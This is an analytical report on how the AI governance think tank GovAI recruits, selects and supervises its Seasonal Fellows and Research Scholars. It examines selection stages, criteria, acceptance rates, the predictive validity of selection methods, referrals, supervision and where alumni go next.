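# How GovAI Selects and Mentors Its Fellows and Research Scholars

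## GovAI's programmes and how fellows were chosen up to mid-2025

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a think tank with offices in London and Washington, DC. Its researchers study how governments, companies and other institutions should steer the development and use of AI. It also trains people to work in AI governance, mainly through the Seasonal Fellowship, a three-month stay at one of its offices. The fellowship drew 18,000 applications in 2025, according to GovAI's annual report for that year (GovAI, 2026).

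GovAI began in 2016 as a research group at Yale University, with Allan Dafoe as its founding director. According to a later GovAI footnote, an Oxford programme followed in 2017, and in 2018 the centre took its present name inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its report on that year, GovAI said it had five full-time researchers.

GovAI's affiliation with Oxford ended after Dafoe was offered a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2021. The university told GovAI that he could not hold both positions, but GovAI could remain an Oxford centre only if he did. GovAI had already been considering setting up a nonprofit, partly because it would involve less administration, and now did so. Ben Garfinkel, a member since the group's time at Yale, became director.

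GovAI dates its independence in two ways. Its website gives 2021, the year it left the university. It then worked under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lends a project its legal status. The first sponsor was the Centre for Effective Altruism, and in 2024 GovAI was still preparing to leave its sponsor, by then Effective Ventures (GovAI, 2024). When GovAI calls 2025 its first full year as an independent organisation, it means independence from the sponsor. Its UK office stayed in Oxford until April 2025, when GovAI moved it to King's Cross in central London.

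### Why a research group trains people

GovAI gives the same reason in several annual reports: the institutions that make decisions about AI do not have enough people who understand it. In the report for 2025, Garfinkel described expertise and staffing inside key institutions, especially government bodies, as "normally uncomfortably scarce". Even good research on AI regulation is of little use to a ministry if nobody there has time to read it. In its report on 2023, the year of the first global AI Safety Summit and a long US executive order on AI, GovAI wrote that it had seen more job openings in AI governance than ever before, and that governments and companies were struggling to hire or train people to fill them.

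GovAI also recruits staff from its programmes, so it has a direct stake in whom it admits as well as a general wish to help the field. Lennart Heim, who became well known for work on computing hardware as a policy tool, arrived as a Winter Fellow with limited experience, became a Research Scholar and then joined the staff, within about two years. GovAI called Heim "in many ways an advertisement" for its training. In 2025 it offered longer-term posts to three former Research Scholars, one of whom, John Halstead, now leads its team on threat modelling (working out how people might use AI to cause harm).

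### Three positions with similar names

The Seasonal Fellowship is the shortest and largest of GovAI's full-time programmes. Fellows spend three months at the office, usually in winter or summer, where they do a supervised project and attend seminars and Q&As with experts. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* is open to everyone from early-career people to experienced researchers and policy professionals from neighbouring fields. For summer 2026, GovAI added an Applied Track in London as a trial. It is for people with a background in communications, operations, programme management or similar work, who do a project other than traditional research. The Washington edition, the DC Fellowship, dates from October 2025 and focuses on US policy.

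The Research Scholar position lasts a year. Fundit's *GovAI Research Scholar*, a repost of GovAI's advertisement, describes it as a visiting position for researchers and practitioners, who are free to do policy, social-science or technical research, advise policymakers, or start a new project. Past scholars have gone on secondment to government departments, and one group's work led to a new organisation that builds safety evaluations for AI companies. GovAI hosted 15 scholars in 2025 and includes visiting positions in its count of full-time staff.

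Despite their title, Research Fellows are staff on renewable two-year contracts and do not take part in the fellowship. Fundit's *GOVAI Research Fellows*, another reposted advertisement, describes them as experienced researchers who help to shape GovAI's research and mentor early-career colleagues. A Research Fellow may well supervise a fellow on the Research Track.

GovAI's fellowship titles have been easy to confuse since at least October 2021, when it relaunched as a nonprofit and advertised for Research Fellows and Summer Fellows in the same announcement. The Research Fellow post required a demonstrated ability to produce excellent research, while the Summer Fellow post was for early-career people who wanted to spend three months learning about the field. The Future of Humanity Institute also had a Research Scholars Program in 2018, which was a different scheme from GovAI's. "GovAI fellow"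 on a CV could mean a summer or several years, and readers can only tell which from the dates.

### The early cohorts and the first full calls

GovAI launched its fellowship in 2019, when it received more than 250 applications and took five fellows for the summer, an acceptance rate of at most 2%. In 2020 it took seven fellows and put the rate at around 5%, which implies roughly 140 applications. Neither year's annual report explains how GovAI chose the fellows. The cohorts stayed small for some time, with 12 fellows in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

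For the summer of 2023, GovAI announced three selection rounds: a written submission, a remote work test (an exercise meant to resemble the job) and an interview. The same three rounds appear in GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2024* and *Summer Fellowship 2025*, and in its first call for Washington, *DC Fellowship 2025/26*.

| Call | Intended applicants | Place | Stipend | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
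| Summer 2023 | Early-career researchers | Oxford | Enough for accommodation, travel and living costs; no sum given | Written submission, paid remote work test, interview |
| Summer 2024 | Early-career people, or people new to the field | Oxford | £9,000 plus travel support | Written submission, paid remote work test, interview |
| Summer 2025 | Early-career people, or established professionals new to the field | London | £11,000 plus travel support | Written submission, paid remote work test, interview |
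| DC 2025/26 | Early- and mid-career professionals with the right to work in the US | Washington, DC | $18,000 plus travel support | Written submission, remote work test of under 30 minutes, interview |

Almost everything in the table changes over the two and a half years except the last column. The DC call is the only one that gives a time limit for the work test and the only one that does not describe the test as paid. GovAI may have shortened the test for Washington, or it may have stated a length it had previously left out. The timetable was much the same each time, with roughly a month between stages. For summer 2023, GovAI closed applications on 15 January, planned work tests for February and interviews for March, and promised decisions in April. For the DC round, it planned work tests for May and decisions for early July.

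The criteria hardly moved either. In all four calls GovAI looked for the same four strengths:

- **Quality of work:** clearly written, insightful and even-handed research, with particular weight on strong reasoning and concise prose. For Washington, GovAI added policy advice as an alternative to research.
- **Relevant expertise:** skills or knowledge likely to help with AI governance, which GovAI defined loosely and did not tie to a degree.
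- **Judgement:** the ability to choose between research directions, and a good sense of which ones are feasible.
- **Team fit:** openness to feedback, intellectual honesty, comfort in expressing uncertainty, and a serious interest in a career in the field.

GovAI would also accept "positive signs of being able to develop them". This standard was generous but hard to apply, because selectors had to judge how someone might develop, and past achievement is only indirect evidence of that.

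### What each stage can reveal

GovAI did not specify in these calls which stage assessed which criterion, so the matching below is an inference from what each exercise requires applicants to do.

The written submission is the best place for applicants to describe their background and explain why they want to enter the field. Expertise was one of the four things GovAI wanted, and no exercise it set could show that an applicant had spent six years in a trade ministry or knew how chip factories work. GovAI listed the required materials for 2023 and 2024 on the application form itself, so the calls don't show how much of the submission was a record of past work and how much was new writing. Either way, applicants prepare it in their own time, with as much help as they can find. A polished submission is decent evidence that an applicant can eventually produce good work, but weaker evidence of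 how they reason about a question that is new to them. A strong record also partly reflects the opportunities they had to build one.

The work test fills that gap. GovAI sets the task, so the selectors can compare the results more fairly than they can compare a doctorate in economics with a career in the civil service. Of the three stages, it most directly tests the first criterion, clear reasoning in clear prose. It also makes the statement in every call that the fellowship has no strict degree requirements somewhat more credible, because a person without a degree can do the exercise as well as anyone. But only applicants who pass the first round take the test, so if the selectors lean on credentials when they read the written submissions, it comes too late to help the people it would help most. With 9,700 applications in 2024 and places for fewer than 40 fellows, selection must have depended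 heavily on that first reading.

Remote tests are also limited because GovAI sees only the finished work and has to guess how the applicant produced it. An interviewer can ask how the applicant arrived at an answer, object to it, and see whether they defend a weak point, drop a strong one too quickly, or say plainly that they do not know. Openness to feedback and comfort with uncertainty are both on GovAI's list, and both are difficult to judge from a finished document. However, interviews can favour people who talk well, while a research project consists mostly of reading and writing.

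Judgement seems to me the hardest of the four criteria for this process to reach.

Fellows spend their first week or two exploring topics before they settle on a proposal, and the rest of the three months depends on that choice. An exercise of under 30 minutes can sample an applicant's reasoning, but it can hardly show whether they would pick a question worth three months of work or notice partway through that it had no answer. Asking about research ideas in an interview helps a little. Supervising fellows while they choose a topic is partly a safeguard against what the selection process can't assess.

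### From early-career researchers to established professionals

The stages stayed the same, but GovAI changed whom it wanted to apply. In the 2021 relaunch, it described the fellowship as a programme for "junior AI governance researchers". GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022) refers to "early-career individuals", and the 2023 call was also for early-career researchers. GovAI first widened this group in the Summer 2024 call, which added "individuals new to the field". Taken literally, this already included people well into another career, such as a 50-year-old lawyer who had never worked on AI.

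Within months, GovAI was explicitly inviting "established professionals new to the field". The phrase appears in a call that Ogar (2024) reposted in August 2024 as *Center for the Governance of AI Winter Fellowship 2025 (£9,000 stipend)*, and again in the Summer 2025 call. In 2025, GovAI also began to count professional experience, alongside graduate study and research experience, as the sort of background it expected in the most promising candidates. It acknowledged that a full-time, in-person stay might be an obstacle for senior professionals and academics, and offered to make accommodations for "candidates with exceptional profiles". The stipend helps explain why accommodations were needed, since £11,000 for three months is equivalent to £44,000 a year, which is reasonable for a recent graduate but a steep pay cut for many people in mid-career.

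In its report on 2023, GovAI said it was already considering a separate programme for mid- to late-career professionals, among other possibilities. The fellowship may have absorbed that plan, though GovAI does not connect the two.

The calls are good evidence of whom GovAI hoped to attract, but poor evidence of who got in. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2024 Wrap Up* describes a cohort with "a range of prior experience". This is little evidence of a wider intake, because the wrap-up for 2022, when the programme was still for early-career people, uses the same words.

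The first DC call went furthest, describing its audience at the outset as "early- and mid-career professionals". GovAI asked for people from government, academia, industry and civil society and from a broad set of political perspectives, a condition the UK calls did not include. For its UK programme, GovAI had accepted applicants from anywhere in the world and could sponsor their visas, but in Washington it would consider only people who already had the right to work in the United States. By the *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, GovAI had raised the stipend to $21,000, was welcoming promising undergraduates alongside experienced professionals, and had added an automated reasoning assessment to the first round.

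## How fellows have been selected since mid-2025

GovAI added the reasoning assessment when it was struggling to read all its applications. Its summer 2025 job advertisement *Hiring Manager* describes the organisation as "constrained on vetting capacity" and says that picking the best cohort is getting progressively harder. Fellowship applications rose 86%, from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). By September 2026, GovAI was receiving nearly 20,000 applications a year for around 100 places, according to its *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*.

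| Year | Applications | Fellows | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9,700 | about 36 | 0.37% |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 74 or 81 | 0.41% or 0.45% |
| 2026 | nearly 20,000 | around 100 | 0.5% |

The annual report gives two totals for fellows in 2025, 74 in the director's note and 81 in the chapter on talent, and does not explain the difference. The higher number fits the rest of the report better, because GovAI calls 100 places in 2026 an increase of nearly 25%, and the increase from 74 would be 35%. The table's figure of 36 for 2024 comes from GovAI's statement that 81 was a 125% increase on the year before.

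Another reason these rates are approximate is that a year's applications partly fill the next year's cohorts. For example, people who applied in the summer of 2025 became fellows in January 2026. Dividing the roughly 100 places planned for 2026 by the 18,000 applications of 2025 gives a rate of 0.56%. All of these calculations give a rate of roughly one in 200.

An applicant's odds have improved slightly since 2024 because GovAI added places faster than applications grew. London cohorts now have 40–50 people and, according to GovAI's *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, Washington cohorts have about 20. The odds may improve again in 2027, when two cohorts in each city would give GovAI room for 120 to 140 fellows. The selectors' workload is the bigger problem, since reading 20,000 applications at five minutes each takes about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year for one person.

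### The Winter 2027 round, step by step

Written applications for the winter 2027 London Research Track were due by 23:59 on 12 July 2026. GovAI then invited some applicants to take an automated abstract reasoning assessment lasting about 20 minutes. Such tests usually ask people to find the rule behind a series of shapes or symbols, so they require no knowledge of AI or policy.

Applicants who advanced were due to receive a paid, remote work test in August. A remote interview and reference checks followed in September, and GovAI planned to send final decisions in October. The fellowship starts on 18 January 2027, six months after the application deadline, and ends on 9 April. Successful applicants who need a visa must spend part of the wait in the country where they apply for it.

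The assessment first appears in GovAI's mid-2025 call, *Winter Fellowship 2026*, which describes it only as an "automated assessment". *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* specifies that it tests abstract reasoning. That call also announces four stages but lists only three, leaving out the work test. This was probably a mistake, since the next Washington call includes the work test.

GovAI does not publish how heavily it filters applicants before they take the assessment, so it is unclear how much the assessment changes selection. GovAI calls it "a pathway to the second round" but does not give a pass mark or explain whether the score still counts later. In the calls for 2026, GovAI expected to send out the assessment "shortly after submission", which suggests a fairly light first cut, given the thousands of applications. If so, the assessment helps people who have thin CVs but reason well, because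 a good score can carry them to the work test. If GovAI reads the applications closely first, those people may never take the assessment, and everyone else has one more hurdle.

Applications for the following round, summer 2027, closed on 22 November 2026 for both London tracks and for Washington. The fellowships run from 7 June to 27 August, according to GovAI's opportunities page. The careers charity 80,000 Hours lists the pay as £14,000 in London and about $25,000 in Washington, up from £12,000 and $21,000 for winter. In the previous summer round, GovAI scheduled work tests for January, interviews for February and decisions for March. If GovAI keeps to that timetable, most of the November applicants who reach the work test have yet to take it.

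### Who grades, interviews and recommends

GovAI's job advertisements give the best public account of who selects the fellows. Research Managers, who coach the fellows during the programme, also help choose them. GovAI lists grading applications, interviewing and recommending candidates among the duties of the London post. It tells prospective managers that their recommendations at "decision-meetings" help decide who gets in. Managers can also suggest changes to the selection process.

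A good argument for this arrangement is that a manager who meets 10–15 fellows every week for three months learns which of their picks did well and can use that when grading the next round. But managers may come to favour people who are easy to coach. GovAI prefers research experience in a Research Manager but does not require it, so some of those who grade applicants' research may have done little research themselves.

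A separate hiring team runs the rounds. As GovAI's *Hiring Specialist* sets out, a specialist manages each round from outreach to offers, keeps reviewers on schedule and, for many roles, also evaluates candidates. The junior post is more clerical. GovAI's *Hiring Associate* gives the example of sending a work test to fifty candidates, collecting the results and passing them to reviewers. That number may be only illustrative, since the team also hires staff.

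GovAI does not publish who makes the final decision, how many people grade each application, or whether future supervisors see the candidates. In late 2026 it was advertising for a Head of Hiring, so some of this may change.

### What GovAI looks for

The selection criteria have barely changed since the first calls for applications. For the Research Track, GovAI still assesses quality of work, relevant expertise, judgement and team fit, and accepts signs that an applicant could develop these qualities.

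The list of backgrounds has changed more. For winter 2026, GovAI named political science, public policy, computer science, economics, history, sociology, philosophy and law. *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* keeps the first four and replaces the rest with biosecurity, cybersecurity, China studies and risk management, such as auditing. The Winter 2027 list is the same. GovAI describes the list as "by no means" exhaustive and mentions lawyers among its past fellows, so the omission of law may mean little. But the change suggests that GovAI increasingly wants people who know a particular problem in detail and is less interested in general training in the humanities.

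**Applied Track.** Applicants go through the same stages, but the standards differ. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* puts relevant expertise first, meaning skills useful in non-research jobs, and defines quality of work as performing "at the highest level" in one's own area. Judgement means choosing well between projects. GovAI expects a professional record in fields such as communications, events, operations or fundraising, and adds start-ups and the media to the sectors it recruits from. The Research Track is the right choice for people who want to explain research to policymakers, because GovAI expects its researchers to do their own policy engagement.

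As in the first Washington call, applicants to the DC Fellowship need the right to work in the United States, and GovAI wants a range of political backgrounds. It does not explain how it learns applicants' views or how much weight it gives them. GovAI says staff at Washington think tanks, government staffers and local professionals in related work may be able to do the fellowship part-time at a pro-rated salary.

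Senior professionals and academics can request the accommodations GovAI offers in London by emailing a CV and a short explanation of the adjustments they would need. GovAI presents these as changes to the fellowship itself, and offers no exemption from the reasoning test or the interview. Some senior officials may be reluctant to take a 20-minute puzzle test for a one-in-200 chance at a three-month post, although the London cohorts have included some.

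### How well these methods predict performance

Psychologists usually judge a selection method by the correlation between candidates' scores and their later performance at work. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. For two decades the standard figures came from *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, 1998). *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang and colleagues, 2022) recalculated them and got lower numbers.

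| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The difference comes mainly from a statistical correction. Researchers can observe performance only in people who were hired, and if the employer used the test to choose them, their scores cluster near the top. This makes the test look less predictive than it would be across all applicants, so analysts adjust the correlation upwards. Sackett and colleagues argued that their predecessors had adjusted too much. Many of the underlying studies tested existing employees who had been hired without the test, so their scores clustered less.

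In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth disagreed in a 2023 reply in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*. They argued that existing employees' scores can cluster a good deal too, and that dropping the correction understates how well tests predict. Sackett and other colleagues have since published an even lower estimate for cognitive tests, 0.22, in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2024), which used only studies from this century.

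Either set of figures supports GovAI's design fairly well. The work test and reasoning test both have some predictive value, and GovAI uses the cheapest method on the most applicants. The reasoning test is the weakest of its tools on the newer figures, but giving it to another thousand applicants costs almost nothing. Cognitive tests like this one also tend to produce larger score gaps between racial groups than structured interviews do, a drawback the averages do not show.

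The interview matters most. Sackett and colleagues estimate that an interviewer who asks everyone the same questions and scores the answers on a fixed scale predicts performance about twice as well as one who simply has a conversation. GovAI does not say which kind of interview it uses.

All of these numbers come from ordinary jobs, where the measure of success is usually a supervisor's rating. GovAI is trying to predict who will do important work in AI governance years later. It says it has built a database of its alumni's careers and plans to use it to refine selection. This should help, but a database of alumni excludes rejected applicants, so it cannot show whether they would have done as well.

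Even a good process misses most of the best people when it accepts one in 200. Suppose GovAI's combined score correlates at 0.4 with later performance, and both are normally distributed. The people it admits would perform, on average, about 1.2 standard deviations above the average applicant, which is a strong cohort, but only around 6% of them would be among the true top 0.5% of the pool. At a correlation of 0.6, which would be remarkably good, the share would be about 15%. GovAI asks in its hiring advertisements how to find the top 30 of 15,000 applications "without missing anyone who might be a good fit", which no known method can do.

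AI makes the early stages even less reliable. By late 2024, GovAI's *Talent Systems Specialist* already listed "the proliferation of AI-assisted applications" as a problem for the new recruit to handle. Yet none of GovAI's fellowship calls since mid-2025 includes a rule on using AI, though the application form or the test instructions may have one. GovAI also does not say whether it supervises the reasoning test. An applicant working at home could give either test to a current AI model, and a selector who sees only the answers would struggle to tell. This is another reason to put more weight on the live interview, which only a small minority of applicants reach.

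### What applying costs

GovAI does not publish how long its application takes. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) records the hours one applicant spent on seven applications to comparable programmes, none of them to GovAI. Each took between about 3 and 22 hours. The longest, for the AI safety research programme MATS, included 13 hours on applications to individual mentors and 3 on a work test, and ended in rejection. The application to ERA, another fellowship, took three and a half hours and led to an offer, at an acceptance rate yeedrag believed to be about 1%. The hours are more informative than the results, because yeedrag was unusually successful, with three offers from seven applications.

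If the average GovAI applicant spends two hours applying, 20,000 applications take 40,000 hours, or 400 hours for every place. The two-hour figure is a guess, set below yeedrag's range because most applicants never reach the later stages. A fellow working 40 hours a week for twelve weeks works 480 hours. Applicants would therefore spend nearly as much time in total applying for the fellowship as fellows spend doing it, and almost all of those applicants would be rejected.

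The calculation is more favourable for an individual applicant. Spending two hours on a one in 200 chance is worthwhile if a place is worth more than 400 hours of one's time, and it could easily be worth more to someone hoping to change career. The odds also vary between applicants. A biosecurity researcher who writes well has a far better chance than one in 200, while someone who sent the same form to thirty programmes has a worse one. Selecting in stages also reduces the burden on applicants, because GovAI turns most people away before the longer exercises and pays those who do the work test.

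Very low published odds may discourage good people from applying. An applicant to several fellowships, who was eventually admitted to MATS, makes this point in *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* and recommends that programmes publish more about whom they have accepted. The same writer complains that vague timetables favour people with plenty of free time over the best candidates. GovAI does reasonably well here, since it announces the month of each stage in advance. It would do better if it also gave the length of the London work test, so that someone with a full-time job or small children could plan for it.

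Nearly every applicant is rejected, so what happens afterwards matters too. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post updated in September 2026, compares rejection letters from more than 20 organisations, including GovAI. The post does not reproduce GovAI's letter, but it argues against sending everyone the same one. Applicants who narrowly missed a place need encouragement to reapply, and those who chose the wrong kind of programme need directions to a better one. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, has seven versions of its letter, and MATS sent one applicant who reached the third round detailed comments on their work test.

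GovAI accepts so few applicants that a rejection is weak evidence about a person's ability, and a near miss is hardly evidence against them. GovAI seems to recognize that its rejections waste talent. In its *Talent Program Manager* job advert, it asks the successful candidate to design new routes into the field, including for "promising candidates we currently turn away".

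## How Research Scholars are selected and supervised

A Research Scholar costs GovAI far more than a fellow. Scholars in London typically earn at least £75,000 for the year, while a fellow on the winter 2027 programme receives £12,000 for three months. GovAI also pays a 10% pension contribution and offers scholars separate £5,000 budgets for wellbeing, professional development and childcare. Choosing the wrong scholar is therefore expensive, and GovAI appoints few scholars.

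GovAI supported 14 scholars in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), and 15 in 2025, while the number of fellows more than doubled. It planned for 18 to 20 scholars in 2026. These totals overlap because a scholar who starts in September counts towards two calendar years. GovAI welcomed 11 new scholars in 2025, so at least four of that year's 15 had started earlier. GovAI's annual reports don't include application numbers for scholars, so their acceptance rate is unknown.

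### From three stages to four

GovAI has lengthened the selection process twice since 2024. The table compares the 2024 call, *Research Scholar (General)*, with the *Research Scholar* calls from July 2025 and 2026.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written application | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Abstract reasoning assessment | No | No | Yes |
| Paid work tests | One | One | One, or two for some workstreams |
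| Interviews | Usually one | Two | Two |
| Reference checks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Typical UK salary | £60,000–£75,000 | £75,000–£95,000 | £75,000–£103,500 |
| US visa sponsorship | Yes | Yes | Only in exceptional cases |

GovAI began giving the reasoning assessment to scholar applicants a year after it began giving it to fellowship applicants, which makes sense if it introduced the assessment mainly to handle the large number of fellowship applications. The case for using it on scholars is weaker. The assessment helps somewhat to predict performance in most jobs, but serious candidates for this one already have work that GovAI can read, and a report on export controls is much closer to the job than a puzzle about shapes.

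The second interview probably helps more, because any interviewer can like a candidate for poor reasons, and a second opinion makes that less likely to decide the result. GovAI does not name the workstreams that need a second work test. Technical research would be an obvious one, since a general writing exercise can't show whether someone can run an experiment.

GovAI advertised the 2026 round on 21 July, and Fundit lists the deadline as 16 August, so applicants had less than four weeks. GovAI does not give the month of each later stage in its scholar calls, as it does in its fellowship calls. Candidates can ask GovAI for a decision by a particular date, which helps those with another offer.

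In its 2026 advertisement, GovAI added a task that scholars might do during the year: helping to assess applicants for the fellowship and for research posts. This can bring active researchers into the grading alongside the Research Managers. It also means that someone on a one-year contract, perhaps with only months of experience in the field's main institutions, may influence who enters next.

### One application for two jobs

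Since at least 2024, applicants have used the same form for the Research Scholar position and the staff post of Research Fellow, so they don't have to guess whether GovAI will consider them experienced enough for the staff post.

Research Fellows and Research Scholars differ more in what GovAI expects of applicants than in pay. GovAI's *Research Fellow* gives a typical London salary of £84,000 to £103,500, and the top of that range is the same as for scholars. A Research Fellow needs established expertise, usually several years of relevant research or policy experience, and a compelling research proposal.

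According to the Research Fellow advertisement, GovAI will ask candidates for that post who reach the work test to write a detailed research agenda for their first two years, though the scholar advertisement says only that it "may" ask for one. Anyone who wants to be considered for both posts will probably have to write an agenda. People applying only to be scholars do not appear to need one.

GovAI does not explain how it decides which post to consider an applicant for. It also does not say whether it might offer a scholar year to a strong candidate who falls short for the staff job, though that would be a sensible use of the shared form.

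### What scholars must already have done

GovAI now lists five essential qualifications for scholars:

- a serious wish to improve how AI affects the world in the long run
- a record of excellent work or impressive achievements
- a basic knowledge of AI governance
- expertise in a subject that bears on it
- a convincing account of how the year would increase their impact

The criteria for Research Scholars are stricter than those for fellows. A scholar must already have produced excellent work and know something about the field. GovAI will accept fellows who are new to the field and who show signs of developing the qualities it wants.

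GovAI does not give its reasons, though cost is an obvious one. Another is that scholars plan most of their own year, while fellows follow a set programme. A scholar who needs six months to learn the field has only six left to apply that knowledge. Some scholars also work in government departments, where a weak appointment would embarrass GovAI in front of the people it most wants to advise.

The explanation of impact is the most unusual requirement and the easiest to misread. Candidates have to show that the year would change what they can do, not that their subject matters. A civil servant who has worked on AI policy for five years and never had time to publish can make this case easily. A professor with a secure job and a research group may struggle, because they could probably do the same work without GovAI. The requirement is reasonable, but GovAI can't check the answers very well, because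 it can't see how the same candidate would do both with and without the position. This gives an advantage to people who are good at writing about their own careers.

In 2024, GovAI listed eleven qualities it would look for in every candidate. A year later it split the list, keeping some qualities as essential and moving self-direction, intellectual honesty, openness to feedback and the ability to choose projects by their impact to a second group, which successful candidates will "likely" show. A written application can show most of the qualities that remained essential, so the change should make the first round easier to grade. But choosing projects well surely matters more for a scholar than for a fellow, since a scholar can spend a whole year on the wrong one.

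### Backgrounds and location

The position has no educational requirements. GovAI has hired researchers from computer science, political science, public policy, economics, history, philosophy and law, as well as people from government, industry and civil society. It says the most promising candidates typically have a graduate degree or relevant professional experience. GovAI says it has also hired talented scholars with less experience, but an applicant with neither will probably need an unusually good piece of work.

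GovAI interprets relevant expertise broadly. John Lidiard, for example, who became a scholar in 2025, has a bachelor's degree in English and a master's in international security, according to GovAI's *John Lidiard*. Before joining, he was a senior adviser on digital technology policy in the UK government and helped the country's AI Security Institute test how people might misuse AI models. At GovAI he works on UK AI policy.

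GovAI also welcomes scholars who would spend most of the year on applied work, such as organising events. It now also offers would-be founders a one-year salaried post as Entrepreneur-in-Residence, with $150,000 in seed funding from partner funders, and reviews expressions of interest year-round.

Location has become more of a constraint. In 2024, when GovAI was still in Oxford, it reported that a slight majority of its scholars had chosen to live outside the UK. It now prefers scholars to be in London or Washington, though it still considers people elsewhere. It prefers those who focus on US federal policy to be in or near Washington, but it can now support a US visa only in exceptional cases. Even a strong researcher from India or Brazil who wants to spend the year on US policy therefore has a much harder time than in 2024.

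### Recommendations from GovAI's network

Before applications opened in 2026, GovAI published an early version of the call, *Research Scholar*, with a form for recommending candidates. The call says that recommendations from GovAI's network "have always been one of our best routes to strong candidates". Anyone can submit a suitable person's name and contact details, and GovAI then contacts that person and encourages them to apply. GovAI lists running and expanding this "referral pipeline" among the suggested projects for its new Talent Program Manager.

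Referrals can provide information that no work test can. A former colleague may have watched someone work for two years and know whether they finish what they start, admit mistakes and treat junior staff well. Referrals also reach people who are not looking for a job. A mid-career official who would make an excellent scholar may never read a list of AI governance vacancies, but may well reply to a personal email.

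The concern with referrals is that people mostly recommend people they know, who tend to have studied and worked in the same places. GovAI's network is concentrated in Oxford, London and Washington, and in a fairly small number of think tanks, AI companies and government offices. An equally able researcher in Nairobi or Jakarta is less likely to know anyone in it. In the 2024 call, GovAI especially encouraged applications from people outside North America and Western Europe, and relying heavily on referrals would work against that aim.

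How serious the worry is depends on what a referral does. If it only prompts someone to apply, it does little harm to other candidates. If graders can see it and read that application more generously, it gives an advantage that outsiders cannot earn through their work. The published process describes only GovAI encouraging the person to apply, and nothing in the call exempts them from the reasoning assessment, the work test or the interviews. But GovAI does not state whether graders know which applicants were referred, or what share of its scholars were.

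GovAI's statement about its best routes is also hard to interpret without numbers. Referred candidates may do better because they are stronger, or because GovAI's selectors share the tastes of the people who recommended them. GovAI could make the second explanation less likely by hiding referrals from graders until after the work test. Reference checks have a milder version of the same problem, because a reference is more persuasive when the reader already knows and trusts its author.

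### A supervisor, a mentor and a manager

Each scholar has a supervisor from GovAI's team or wider network, who gives feedback on the substance of their work. In 2024, they typically met weekly or fortnightly, depending on the supervisor's availability. In its July 2026 advertisement, GovAI describes weekly meetings as typical. Some supervisors prefer scholars who work in the same office, so remote scholars may have fewer supervisors to choose from.

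Scholars also have a separate mentor. In the 2024 call this person came from inside GovAI, but since 2025 the mentor has been either an external expert or another member of GovAI's team. GovAI does not explain the change. Scholars' twelve-month contracts cannot be renewed, so they will probably need a new employer, and an external mentor at a ministry or an AI company can explain how hiring works there. An external mentor can also give frank advice about GovAI, but a colleague at GovAI is easier to reach and knows more about the scholar's project.

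Scholars get further guidance from a Research Manager, which was also added after the position was created. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) includes plans to give scholars more guidance in 2024 and integrate them more closely into existing research. That year GovAI hired Stephen Clare as a Research Manager, partly to support the scholars. The 2024 call does not mention a Research Manager, but in calls since 2025 GovAI has promised every scholar support from one. Scholars also present unfinished work to colleagues at regular work-in-progress sessions, where they can find flaws in their arguments before policymakers read them.

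GovAI gives Research Scholars a lot of support, even though it selects them partly for their independence. Fellows are each supervised too, but scholars have four times as long to act on their supervisor's advice.

### Secondments and later jobs

Some scholars spend part of the year on secondment, working temporarily inside another institution, either part-time or full-time. GovAI has sent people to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that researches and coordinates policy. Two people went to the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit, which studies possible futures. GovAI reports that secondments increased in both 2024 and 2025, but it counts "staff members" and does not give a separate figure for scholars.

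Scholars on secondment learn things that are hard to learn from outside government, such as which official drafts a rule and how little time a minister has to read about it. The department gains scarce expertise, but it also brings in someone from a think tank with its own views on AI regulation. In its calls for scholars, GovAI does not explain who pays for a placement or how it handles conflicts of interest.

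By spring 2024, one member of the first group of scholars was leading a team at the UK think tank Demos, another was heading a major workstream at the US research organisation RAND, and a third had founded an organisation for AI governance dialogues between American and Chinese researchers. The scholar at RAND is almost certainly Lennart Heim, who left GovAI's staff to lead work on technical governance there. Later scholars have gone to the EU AI Office, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank. GovAI chose which moves to report, so these examples are weak evidence of where scholars usually go.

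Other scholars stay at GovAI. Sophie Williams became a Research Fellow after a year as a scholar, and in 2025 she was first author on a paper about regulating companies that modify other developers' AI models.

ERA's *Alumni outcomes* describes Claire, a former ERA fellow who became a GovAI scholar and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. ERA also credits Claire with leading the International AI Safety Report while at GovAI. The role was probably narrower, since GovAI lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as the report's first author.

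## How fellows are paired with supervisors, and what alumni do next

In summer 2024, GovAI paired each fellow with a primary mentor from its own team and introduced them to other experts, usually affiliates or alumni. Fellows then settled on a proposal with advice from these mentors and from GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel. Emma Bluemke, the Research Manager at the time, helped them decide whether to aim for a report, a journal article or a blog post.

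That was manageable while cohorts were small. GovAI hosted about 36 fellows in all of 2024, but by early 2025 it was planning for about 30 in each cohort. The figure comes from GovAI's *Research Management Associate/Research Manager (Fellowship)*, a job advertisement for someone to help pair fellows with supervisors and select topics. GovAI's call for winter 2026 no longer lists Garfinkel among the people who advise on the proposal. Each fellow now has one supervisor and one Research Manager.

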